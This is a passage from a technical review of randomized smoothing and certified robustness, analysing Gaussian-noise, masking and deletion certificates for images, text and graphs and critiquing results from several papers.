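| 1.0 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 |

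The gap between the best and worst class grows from 26 points to 52 at σ = 1.0, where the network recognised about 70% of the ships and about a fifth of the cats. The gap narrows at higher σ because the best class also loses accuracy, while the worst is already too low to fall much further. Overall clean accuracy would not show how poorly the network recognises cats.

The pattern is consistent with the theory of shrinking regions but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment measures accuracy, not the shape of the regions. Noise may instead erase the details that distinguish a cat from a dog sooner than it erases the outline of a ship. The cause would then be lost information, and changing the shape of the regions wouldn't help much. Smoothing also didn't cause all of the inequality, since the undefended network already had an 18-point gap.

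### Why training on noise does not restore the balance

Training on noise enlarges the regions of compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that it can also enlarge them too much. In their example, one class forms a single cluster, and another is split between a large cluster nearby and a small one far away. As the training noise grows, the first class's region expands in proportion to σ² and covers the nearby cluster.

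A small invented case shows how. Half of all inputs lie at 0 and belong to class A. Class B has 40% of the inputs at −0.1 and 10% at 0.9. With noise at σ = 0.25, copies from 0 and −0.1 overlap heavily, and a learner that wants to label as many noised copies correctly as possible will mostly favour A, which is more common. Its best choice is to give A everything from about −0.19 to 0.54. Two base classifiers compare as follows:

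| Region given to class A | Noised copies labelled correctly | Inputs correct after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| −0.19 to 0.54 (best for single copies) | 62% | 60% |
| −0.05 to 0.60 | 61% | 100% |

The first classifier is slightly more accurate on single noisy copies, but after the vote it gets every input at −0.1 wrong. With the same noise and data, the second gives every input a majority for its correct class, though that majority is only about 57% to 58% at the two crowded points. Training on noise rewards a classifier for getting individual copies right, but the user needs the majority vote to be right. Mohapatra and colleagues say this mismatch is why noise training fails to remove the inequality.

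They also tried averaging the training loss over more noised copies of each image. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on the worst class was 46% with one copy, 51% with 10, 52% with 25 and 0% with 50. The early gains are about as large as the spread between repeated runs, which was almost five points for the standard method. The collapse at 50 looks more like an optimisation failure than a sign of a fundamental problem, as they interpret it, because more copies only estimate the same training objective more precisely. They recommend avoiding high noise levels and adapting the training noise to the geometry of the data.

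### Labels that noise training cannot fit

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) also attributes part of the accuracy loss to training, but starts from what a network can memorise. Large networks can fit any labels on their training inputs, even random ones. Gao and colleagues ask which labelings a network can still fit when it trains on noisy inputs.

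The proofs apply to a formula that stands in for the network. At every point in the input space, each training input adds weight to its own class in proportion to the density of the noise centered on that input. The formula predicts the class with the largest total weight. An ideal learner that saw only noised copies of the training inputs would make the same predictions.

The main theorem shows that, for any set of three or more training inputs, the formula can reproduce every possible labeling below a critical noise level but not above it. The proof gives one input a different label from all the others. With Gaussian noise, that input contributes 1 to the total at its own location (leaving out a common factor), and another input at distance D contributes exp(−D²/2σ²). Once the contributions of the others add up to more than 1, the formula assigns their label to that input. In an illustration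 with nine points in a plane, the formula reproduces the one deviating label when the noise spreads over a disc of radius 1/8, but not when the radius is 2.

Losing labelings also helps a learner, because with fewer to choose from, it needs fewer examples and its training accuracy better predicts its test accuracy. The loss lowers accuracy only if the true labeling is among those lost.

The theorem doesn't show that this happens with natural data, where an image and its closest neighbours usually share a label. The critical noise level also seems too high to explain the losses on ImageNet. If N training images all lie at least D apart, the critical level is at least D/√(2 ln N). For 1.2 million images, σ = 1.0 is therefore below the critical level if every pair of images is more than 5.3 apart. A distance of 5.3 across 150,000 colour values is a typical difference of three or four steps per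 value on the usual 0–255 scale. Apart from near-duplicates, different photographs differ by far more. Yet the smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 1.0 was about 32 points less accurate than an undefended network.

The theorem is also about training with noise, not about the vote. Gaussian densities centered at different points are linearly independent, so for any finite set of distinct inputs, any labels and any σ, there is a base classifier whose majority vote gives every input its assigned label. The majorities may be far too small to detect with any practical number of noisy copies, and ordinary training is unlikely to find such a classifier. Still, the vote by itself doesn't rule out any labeling of a finite data set. Gao and colleagues argue otherwise from the no-free-lunch theorem, under which every learning method does badly on some distribution. But that is equally true of undefended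 networks, so it can't explain why smoothed ones are worse.

Their random-label experiment tests memorisation directly. They gave every MNIST image a random digit as its label, trained a small network for 200 epochs at several noise levels, and repeated this 30 times. Without noise, the network always reached 100% accuracy on the training images. This accuracy fell steadily as σ rose, and the vote lowered it further. Test accuracy stayed around 10%, the level expected by chance.

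Noise makes arbitrary labels harder to fit. But random labels put different digits on nearly identical images, which natural labels mostly avoid, and noise does the most damage in that situation. A network that can no longer memorise random labels may still classify digits just as well. Training loss was also higher with noise, and since every run had the same number of epochs, some of the drop may reflect slower learning.

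Using the natural labels, Gao and colleagues compared networks trained with and without noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. Smoothed networks trained without noise lost most of their accuracy at much lower noise levels than those trained with it, at the levels where the vote was starting to protect against attacks. For networks trained with noise, accuracy on clean images still fell steadily as σ rose, while the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, as the group's theory predicts. Accuracy under attack rose at first, but beyond some point more noise lowered it too.

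They also tested noise-trained networks without the vote and found their robustness close to that of the smoothed networks, especially at low noise levels. The comparison isn't quite even, because they attacked the smoothed networks with a method built for smoothing and the others with a standard one. A network without the vote has no certificate, so a stronger attack might still break it.

### Changes spread over every pixel

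Gaussian noise gives certificates that cover changes up to a certain ℓ2 size. Many studies of attacks instead limit the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. For example, an attacker may be allowed to alter every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Over a photograph with 150,000 colour values, these small changes can add up to an ℓ2 size of about 12.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that no choice of noise gets around this. Their argument has three steps:

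1. Suppose a certificate must hold for every possible base classifier whenever the leading class is ahead by a share δ of the votes. Then shifting the noise by any permitted attack may change the probability of any event by at most δ. Otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change the result.
2. Noise that hides a shift in one direction must be spread out in that direction, by an amount that grows with the length of the shift.
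3. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can make shifts of length ε√d, and at least d/2 such directions (very slightly shorter in some dimensions) are perpendicular to one another. The noise has to be widely spread in all of them.

It follows that for ℓ∞ the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the coordinates. For ℓp norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it must grow as d^(1−2/p), and for ℓ2 it need not grow at all. The simple existing method of certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is therefore close to the best possible for ℓ∞. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this method turns an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 into an ℓ∞ radius of less than half a step out of 255 in each colour value.

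To certify 8 steps with 100,000 copies, Gaussian noise would need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The theorem's minimum is much lower. For a lead of half the votes, it requires typical noise of about 0.6 per colour value, while Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 18. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how fast the noise must grow than how much is needed.

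The theorem doesn't prove that in high enough dimensions the noise will obscure the image and make the classifier useless, although Blum and colleagues draw that conclusion. Cohen and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt it when they observed that larger images tolerate more noise. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies √d by four, and so quadruples the noise that an ℓ∞ certificate requires. But averaging each block of 16 pixels also reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the two effects cancel if the extra pixels only repeat what the smaller image shows.

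The same reasoning limits the result about balls. A classifier that averages blocks ignores differences within a block, so its class regions extend without limit in those directions, and only the dimensions of the averaged picture matter. The defence fails when the extra coordinates carry separate information that the classifier needs, such as a fine texture that alone distinguishes two species. Blum and colleagues also require a certificate that works for every base classifier, so a method could in principle do better by using information about the network beyond its vote shares.

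### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Cohen and colleagues compare the trade-off they found to a 2019 result by Tsipras and colleagues that networks trained to resist attacks tend to lose ordinary accuracy as they become more robust. If every robust classifier had to lose accuracy this way, it would be wrong to blame smoothing for the loss.

Some conflict between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable when inputs from different classes lie very close together. Suppose that 10 of 100 inputs form five pairs, each with one input from each class, less than 2r apart, and that all other inputs are far apart. A boundary halfway between the members of each pair gets all 100 inputs right, but only 90 can withstand every change of size r. Giving both members of each pair the same label gets only 95 right, but all 95 can be robust. Whatever the method, raising robust accuracy from 90%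 to 95% on these inputs means lowering clean accuracy from 100% to 95%.

Some inputs are truly ambiguous. If people call the same blurred picture a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, no classifier can agree with them more than 70% of the time. This limit also applies to the undefended model, so ambiguity alone does not add to the clean accuracy lost through smoothing.

If all inputs from different classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r by giving every point within r of an input that input's label. However, this doesn't guarantee that smoothing can produce such a classifier.

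Consider a single input of class A in 3,072 dimensions, surrounded by inputs of class B at a distance of exactly 1. The obvious base classifier assigns class A to a ball of radius 0.5 around the class A input. It classifies every input correctly and withstands any change smaller than 0.5. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, almost no noised copy of the class A input lands in that ball, so the smoothed classifier labels it B. Enlarging the ball to a radius of 13.9 makes the smoothed classifier correct for both classes, but with only 54% of the vote, which certifies a radius of about 0.025. By symmetry, no other base classifier does better for both classes at this noise level. Reducing σ to about 0.04 increases the certified radius to only about 0.15 with 100,000 noised copies, less than a third of what the unsmoothed classifier can withstand.

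In this example, the poor trade-off comes from Gaussian smoothing, not from the data. Real training sets have far too few images to surround one another in thousands of directions, so smoothing may do much better on photographs. How much better depends on where the images of other classes lie around each photograph, and on whether training produces a base classifier that works well with voting over noisy copies.

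## Why guarantees by masking need very sparse inputs

A defender who adds Gaussian noise can choose a low noise level and accept a small certified radius. Masking has no such mild setting, because certifying a text against even one changed word requires hiding more than half of the words in every copy. The certificate itself imposes this requirement, however good the model is.

### The certificate

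Levine and Feizi's proof for pixels applies unchanged to words, because the classifier's vote can change only on copies that show a replaced word. Suppose a text has N words, each copy shows k of them chosen at random, and an attacker replaces r words.

1. The probability that a copy shows none of the changed words is ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n.
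2. The attack can therefore lower the leading class's share by at most 1 − ρ.
3. The answer is safe if p_A − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

For one changed word, ρ equals 1 − k/N, and the condition becomes k/N < p_A − 1/2. So fewer than half of the words can be visible even if the base classifier labels every copy correctly, and the limit is lower if it mislabels some. In an example from Levine and Feizi, a classifier correctly labels 59.6% of the copies of an ImageNet photograph. To certify the photograph against a change to one colour value, at most 9.6% of the values can be visible in each copy.

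No proof that uses only p_A can weaken this condition, because some base classifier loses exactly 1 − ρ of the votes. Suppose a classifier votes for class A on every copy of the original text that shows an attacked position, and on just enough of the other copies to bring A's share up to p_A. If it votes for B whenever it sees one of the attacker's replacement words, A's share after the attack is exactly p_A − (1 − ρ). A better certificate would need other information about the base classifier, such as evidence that a single odd word seldom changes its vote. The same example disproves the weaker condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, that *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives for its language-model defense.

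With more than two classes, a defender can instead require p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ), where p_B is the runner-up class's share. Even a perfect classifier, with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, meets this condition only if ρ exceeds one half.

### How many words can stay visible

If five words of a 100-word text are changed, the probability ρ that none of them is visible is 0.520 with 12 visible words and 0.491 with 13. Even a perfect classifier needs ρ above 0.5 for a guarantee, so it can see at most 12 words. If p_A is 0.9, ρ must exceed 0.6, which lowers the limit to 9 words.

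The table gives the limits for other numbers of changes. When N is very large, the visible share must stay below the fraction in the "long text" columns. For a perfect classifier, this fraction is 1 − (1/2)^(1/r). The other columns give the largest permitted number of visible words.

| Changed words | Long text, p_A = 1 | Long text, p_A = 0.9 | 100 words, p_A = 1 | 100 words, p_A = 0.9 | 20 words, p_A = 1 |
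|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 49 | 39 | 9 |
| 2 | 29.3% | 22.5% | 29 | 22 | 5 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 6 | 4 | no certificate |

When r is more than a few words, the limit for a perfect classifier is roughly kr/N < 0.69, which means that each copy must show fewer than about 0.7 changed words on average. Doubling the number of changes that the certificate covers therefore roughly halves the amount of text that can be left unmasked.

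### A refined bound for text

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, point out that an attack can take away only votes that the leading class already had. Let β be the leading class's share of the votes, before the attack, among the copies that show a position the attack changes. The class can then lose at most β(1 − ρ), and the condition becomes p_A − β(1 − ρ) > 1/2. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't relax the limit for a perfect classifier, since β is then 1.

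For other classifiers, β depends on which words the attacker will change, and the defender doesn't know that. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by drawing positions at random and averaging the results. The average was so close to p_A that they used p_A in place of β. This simplifies the condition to p_A × ρ > 1/2. With p_A = 0.9 and five changes in 100 words, it would allow 10 visible words instead of 9.

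However, the two numbers had to agree. Every copy shows the same number of words, so a random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with any copy. The overlapping copies are therefore a fair sample of all copies, and the average β equals p_A for every classifier. We can't infer anything from this agreement about an attacker who picks the most influential words.

Suppose that each copy shows 42% of the words, that p_A is 0.9, and that every copy showing the word "love" votes for the leading class. If the attacker replaces "love" and all of those copies then vote for another class, the leading class drops from 90% to 48% and loses. The simplified condition would certify this text because 0.9 × 0.58 is about 0.52, which is above 0.5, but Levine and Feizi's condition would not.

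Some published certificates exceed even the limit for a perfect classifier. On SST2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, Zeng and colleagues report a median certificate of one word with only 20% of the words masked. With 80% visible, an attack on one word could change up to 80% of the votes. The likely cause is an error in the printed algorithm, which raises the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. If the experiments used the algorithm as printed, all of the reported medians are one word too high, including the five words for news topics. *MaskPure* (2024), which fills in the masked words with a language model before classifying the text, follows a similar procedure and reports a median of one word with only 10% masked, which the theorem can't support either.

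### Missing information and unfamiliar input

When each copy shows 12 of 100 words, a given word appears in 12% of the copies, a given pair in 1.3%, and a given trio in about 0.14%. If the right answer depends on both "not" and "good", or on both a number and its unit, nearly every copy is missing at least one of the words needed. No model can recover the missing words from that copy, though it may still predict the answer well if the visible words make one reading more likely.

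Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a text whose only emotional word is "love". They argue that the vote becomes unreliable once more than half of the copies hide that word. This is clearly true if the classifier answers "neutral" on every copy without the word. If it must choose between positive and negative, the vote can still succeed, but the classifier has to guess almost evenly between the two when the word is hidden.

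If two texts differ only in one word, "love" in the first and "hate" in the second, and each masked copy shows 10% of the words, then 90% of the copies hide that word and are the same for both texts. A majority vote gives both texts the right label only if the classifier labels between 44% and 56% of these shared copies positive. With 40% of the words visible, the range widens to between 17% and 83%. Heavy masking therefore requires the classifier to split almost evenly on the shared copies, which ordinary training doesn't aim for.

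A certificate for one changed word would be a mistake on these texts anyway, since it would guarantee the same label after someone replaced "love" with "hate". Such a guarantee only counts changed words, so it treats a harmless synonym the same as a reversal of meaning. Where single words decide the answer, some of the conflict between accuracy and certified robustness therefore comes from the choice of guarantee. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) suggest in *CERT-ED* that sensitivity to words like "not" may explain why film reviews lost the most clean accuracy among their five data sets.

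Unfamiliar input causes errors even when the visible words are enough to understand the request. Cheng and colleagues report that standard language models become erratic and invent content when they have to infer the request from, say, half of its tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes).

Small amounts of masking can be harmless or even useful. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) tested random masking as a way to undo attacks that had already succeeded. On news articles, masking 5% of the words restored the correct label in up to 63% of cases. Masking more words brought no further improvement and substantially reduced clean accuracy. Certifying a prediction against a single changed word requires masking ten times as much, or 50% of the words.

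That drop could come from either loss, because each additional mask removes information and makes the text look less like the training data. Fine-tuning the model on masked text helps separate the two, since any accuracy it recovers had been lost to unfamiliarity. The remaining loss is only an upper bound on the loss from missing information, because better training might recover more.

### Long texts and short prompts

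A masked copy loses less information when the text repeats its evidence more often. Suppose that 20 words in a 100-word article each reveal its topic. A copy with 12 visible words shows at least one of them 94% of the time. If only one word reveals the topic, the chance falls to 12%. Topic classification and spam detection often resemble the first case. A request to a language model may be closer to the second, since changing a date, a name or a phrase like "shorter than" can change what the user wants.

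Longer texts also help, because more words remain after masking. With 90% of the words masked, a 38-word news item retains about four words, while a 385-word article retains about 38. Of the data sets that Huang and colleagues used, those with the shortest and longest texts average roughly 38 and 385 words. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) observe that longer texts tolerate higher deletion rates, and argue that a single rate for all lengths gives a poor trade-off.

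But length hardly helps if the attacker can change a fixed share of the words rather than a fixed number. For a guarantee against changes to 5% of the words, even with a perfect classifier, at most 12 words can stay visible in a 100-word text and at most 13 in a 10,000-word text.

Prompts are often short, and an attacker may control much of the text. If the attacker can replace 20 of 100 tokens, each masked copy can show at most three tokens for a certificate to be possible. If the attacker controls half of the tokens or more, masking cannot give a certificate, because even a copy with one visible token has at least a 50% chance of showing a tampered one.

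Cheng and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter an application's own instructions and formatting, so they keep these visible in every copy. This should make the copies easier to read. But the calculation then counts only the user's tokens, so the limits in the table still apply in full to the user's text. The system can therefore receive the full instruction to summarise a document for a customer but too little of what the customer asked.

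### Ways to hide a word

The proof requires only that a hidden word has no influence on the label of the copy in which it is hidden. Any method of hiding the word that meets this requirement will do, but the choice of method can greatly affect the model's predictions.

A mask symbol keeps every visible word in its original place and shows where words are missing. It suits models such as BERT, which learned to guess masked words during training, so Zeng and colleagues chose BERT-like models. Cheng and colleagues point out that the symbol suits text-generating models much less, because most of them were not trained with it. Even BERT-like models may perform poorly when the symbols greatly outnumber the words. For example, masking 95% of a 385-word article leaves about 19 words scattered among 366 symbols.

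Deletion removes the hidden words and closes the gaps, so the model receives a short text without mask symbols. The remaining words keep their order, but words that were far apart become neighbours, and the original length is lost. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking may work better on short texts, where length can be informative, and deletion on long ones, where there are many masks. In their experiments, deletion had higher clean accuracy on the four data sets with long texts, while masking did better on the one with short texts. These results fit the explanation but do not test it directly.

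Deletion also covers more kinds of attack. Inserting one word shifts every later position, so certificates that count only replaced words no longer apply. The certificate from Huang and colleagues covers insertions, removals and replacements. They delete each word independently with probability p, so r inserted or replaced words all disappear from a copy with probability p^r, which takes the place of ρ. With two classes, the answer is safe against r edits if

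p_A − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2.

Deleting words gives almost the same limits as masking them. Deleting 80% of the words can certify at most three edits, deleting 90% at most six, and deleting 95% at most 13. At a 90% rate, Huang and colleagues report a median of six certified edits on two of their data sets, which is the limit, so a better classifier could not have raised the median there without a higher deletion rate.

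Cheng and colleagues instead block the model's attention to the hidden tokens. Attention passes information between tokens in a language model, so a blocked token can pass nothing on. The visible tokens keep their original position numbers, which deletion would change, and the input contains no symbol unknown to the model. But the model still has to interpret a few scattered tokens without the information the hidden ones contained, so Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune it on such inputs.

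A system can also replace hidden parts with random values, but the classifier then can't tell which values are genuine. Levine and Feizi compared this with masking on images of ImageNet size, at settings where both methods certify one changed value with the same p_A. If all images were equally likely, a masked copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information about the original and a randomly overwritten copy about 51,000, although the masked copy keeps slightly fewer genuine values. Natural images are far from equally likely, so the exact ratio means little, but masking also did better in practice. On MNIST, it achieved a median certificate of eight pixels, compared with four for random replacement in concurrent work by Lee and colleagues.

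The symbol for a hidden pixel seems to matter less, as long as the classifier can recognise it. Levine and Feizi doubled the number of colour channels so that a hidden pixel would differ from every colour. When they used the average grey of the training images instead, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Few pixels in an MNIST image have exactly that shade of grey, so the network could still tell which pixels were hidden.

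### Data that are sparse to begin with

Some data consist mostly of zeros even before masking. In a citation network, for example, only a few of the millions of pairs of papers are linked. A graph neural network classifies each paper, or node, from its attributes and its links to other nodes. An attacker can add or remove links, or change attributes such as which words occur in the paper.

The obvious way to add noise to such data is to flip every entry with the same small probability, which removes some links and adds false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) shows what this does to a citation network of 2,810 papers. Even a 1% flip rate gives each paper about 28 false links on average, alongside about six real ones. The noise removes hardly any real links, but more than four fifths of the links the classifier receives are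 false. A flip rate low enough to preserve the graph would certify almost nothing.

Their solution uses separate rates, p₋ for deleting an existing entry and p₊ for adding a missing one. In one experiment they deleted 40% of the links and added each missing link with a probability of 0.00002. In a graph of about 3,000 papers, this adds roughly 0.06 false links per paper. The classifier then receives an incomplete graph in which nearly every link is real.

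The certificate still assumes the worst base classifier. Only the entries that the attacker changed matter, since the noise affects all others identically in the original and the tampered graph. Bojchevski and colleagues group the noised copies by how many of those entries the noise flipped. All copies in a group have the same ratio of probability under the original graph to probability under the tampered one. The worst classifier places its correct votes in the groups whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor, until they add up to p_A. With r changes there are only r + 1 groups, so the calculation doesn't become harder as the graph grows.

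They measured the benefit by certifying changes to the papers' attributes. The table gives the largest certified number of changes, averaged over papers:

| Noise | Attributes removed by an attacker | Attributes added by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Show a random fifth of the entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
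| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

For the first two methods, Bojchevski and colleagues chose the strongest noise that still left reasonable clean accuracy. They state that the degree of smoothing changed clean accuracy by at most 2%, so the larger certificates apparently did not require a large loss of accuracy. They attribute the gap to sparsity, and describe Levine and Feizi's certificate more generally as giving up tightness for speed. For random masking with two classes, however, the certificate is exact, as the worst-case classifier showed. When a fifth of the entries are shown, no proof that uses p_A alone can certify more than three changes.

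The last row shows why it matters whether an attacker adds or removes entries. With p₊ = 0, the noise only deletes entries. If an attacker adds r entries, the noise deletes all of them from a copy with probability 0.8^r. This falls below one half at the fourth addition, so the limit is three, as for masking. If the attacker removes entries instead, the original input could also have produced every noised copy of the tampered input. A base classifier that is right on nearly all copies of the original must therefore do well on many of these too, so the certificate can be much larger.

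Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate against link removals also helps when an attacker has already added links. Removing those links would recover the clean graph, so a large enough certificate on the observed graph guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer on both. Certificates against links added later remain the hardest to obtain. When a paper has only six links, a few added links to papers of another class can outweigh them, and noise that deletes most of the real links weakens their evidence further.

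## Experiments on images

The usual reference for images is still the ImageNet experiment that Cohen and colleagues ran in 2019. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of three noise levels. For the undefended accuracy, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, list 76.1% for the ready-trained ResNet-50 in the torchvision software library. This is close to the earlier figure of 75.8%, so the rounded losses don't change. It isn't Cohen and colleagues' own training run, so a small part of the loss may come from differences in training. Apart from σ and the loss, which is in percentage points, all figures are percentages:

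| σ | Clean accuracy | Loss | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 9 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 19 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 32 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

At each radius in the table, the lowest noise level that can certify any images certifies the most. More noise helps only at radii that less noise can't certify with 100,000 copies. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 increases the share of correct answers that withstand a change of size 0.5, from 49 of 67 to 38 of 44, but it lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and certified accuracy at that radius by 11 points.

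The paper's summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5. That must be a misprint, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at that noise level is about 1.9, and the 19% is listed under σ = 1.0 in the detailed results. The accuracy loss at radius 2.0 is therefore 32 points, rather than the 19 points lost at σ = 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 83% at σ = 0.12, 77% at 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 47% at 1.0. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 19 points, and it did not improve certified accuracy at radius 1.0, which was 22% at both noise levels. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet. Larger images can tolerate more noise, because averaging ImageNet photographs down to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels would reduce noise of σ = 1.0 to 0.14. But the averaging would also blur away the details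 that separate many of the 1,000 classes, which may explain why the two drops don't differ more.

### What changes along with the noise

These figures show the combined effect of choosing a higher noise level and retraining for it. They don't isolate the effect of the noise at test time, because each row describes a different network. A network trained at σ = 1.0 may have learned less about fine detail, or may have needed longer training.

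Sun and colleagues later used plain Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 and reached clean accuracies three to five points higher than Cohen and colleagues had at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Better training, without any new method, could probably have avoided at least that much of the original loss.

Differences in model size and extra training data also affect comparisons between papers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a much larger system. Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, so comparing them with networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone would not isolate the effect of the defense.

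Cohen and colleagues separated the effects of training noise and voting noise by voting at σ = 0.5 with networks trained at several noise levels. Certified accuracy was highest when the two levels matched, and training with too little noise lowered it more than training with too much. The benefit of matching is plausible because noise at a given level varies little in size. On an ImageNet photograph, noise has a length of 194, give or take about 0.4, at σ = 0.5 and a length of 97 at σ = 0.25, so a network trained at one level practically never sees an example of the other.

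### How noise-aware training works

Each time an image comes up in training, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise and asks the network for the original label. Otherwise training proceeds as usual. Cohen and colleagues justify this in three steps:

1. The goal is a high probability that the base classifier labels a noised copy correctly. Training should therefore maximise the logarithm of that probability, summed over the training images.
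2. A label is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement. The network's softmax score for the correct class, a number between 0 and 1, serves as a smooth substitute.
3. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average score is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Ordinary training on noised copies maximises the second quantity, and so pushes up a lower bound on the first.

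The goal in the first step also rewards enlarging a majority that is already correct, which doesn't improve clean accuracy. Raising the probability of the correct label on one image from 0.6 to 0.9 increases its logarithm by 0.41. With two classes, raising the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 corrects a wrong answer but increases the logarithm by only 0.20.

Training with noise still works far better than training without it. At σ = 0.25, Mohapatra and colleagues' ImageNet network, trained on clean images, had a median class accuracy of 10%. The networks and measures differ, but this is so far below the 67% in the table that most of the loss must come from the lack of training on noise.

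Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, also report that certified accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier was trained without noise. They consider the need for noise-aware training a weakness because it can reduce clean accuracy and prevents the defense from being applied to an already trained model as it is. Their alternative runs the network once on the clean image, uses a linear approximation to estimate how noise would change the class scores, and draws simulated votes from that estimate.

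This avoids training on noise, but it makes the guarantee harder to establish. The method's confidence bound covers random variation in the simulated draws, not the error of the approximation. The approximation assumes that the noise is small, and a noise vector of length 194 is not obviously small. A certificate for the real vote would also need a limit on how far the simulated vote can differ from it.

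### When theory says noise training helps

Pal and Sulam (2023) ask in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* whether noise-aware training should help even a learner that makes no avoidable mistakes. They consider two classes and an ideal classifier that knows the correct label of every point. Their answer depends on the distance between separate regions of the same class, which they call the interference distance.

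When these regions are far apart, training on noise increases the error. Suppose class A occupies discs of radius 10 in a plane, more than 6 apart, and inputs are spread evenly over the plane. The noise is uniform over a disc of radius 6. A vote with the ideal clean classifier shrinks each disc to a radius of about 9.4, because less than half of the noise around a point on a curved edge lands inside. This misclassifies about 12% of class A. If the learner also trains on this noise, it first learns the smaller disc, and the vote shrinks that disc again, to about 8.7, which doubles the error on class A to about 24%.

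When the regions are close together, training noise can fill the gaps between them. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line from −4 to 4, and class A occupies the stretches from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1. The vote uses noise spread evenly over ±1.9:

| Training noise | What the base classifier learns | Largest vote for A | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both stretches, with the gap | 47% | 77.5% |
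| ±0.3 | One stretch from −1 to 1 | 53% | 97.5% |
| ±1.9 | No class A at all | 0% | 77.5% |

Without training noise, class A never gets a majority, so it is never predicted. A little training noise closes the gap, which misclassifies the few inputs inside it but gives class A enough votes to win everywhere else. If the gap were 0.4 wide instead of 0.2, training noise of ±0.3 would no longer close it, and the benefit would disappear. The last row shows that the common practice of using the same noise for training and voting isn't always best.

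Pal and Sulam prove that both kinds of case exist. They also derive an upper bound on the error that holds for class regions of any shape and rises with the training noise. The error itself doesn't necessarily rise, and they show that the bound is far from the true error in some of the cases where noise training helps.

Their formula for the ideal noise-trained classifier also contains a mistake. It averages the labels around a point weighted only by the noise distribution, when it should also weight them by how often inputs occur at each place. Suppose a noised copy lands midway between an image of class A and an image of class B that is one-ninth as common. An ideal learner would give A a probability of 90%, while the formula gives it 50%. The two agree when inputs are spread evenly, as in the examples above, so the basic point still holds. But photographs are far from evenly spread, so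 the general bound doesn't describe a network trained on noised photographs.

Their experiments support the geometric idea in the setting where it should hold. They placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100 by 100 square and varied the minimum gap between them. With a minimum gap of 3, training noise did not reduce the error at any smoothing strength they tried. With smaller gaps, it reduced the error once the smoothing was strong enough.

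They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1, and smoothed each network at several levels. Some training noise always helped, but the amount that gave the best clean accuracy often differed from the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues found that matching the two noise levels was best for certified accuracy. The results are compatible because certified accuracy also depends on how large the majority is.

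Pal and Sulam interpret the benefit of noise training as a sign that regions of the same class lie close together in real image data. But their theory assumes that the clean-trained classifier labels every noised copy correctly. Real networks trained on clean images fail badly on noised ones, so noise training would help them however far apart the regions are. Nobody has measured the interference distance for photographs, and Pal and Sulam say it is unclear how to do so efficiently. Their results still undermine the assumption that training noise must equal voting noise.

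### Photographs seen through a narrow strip

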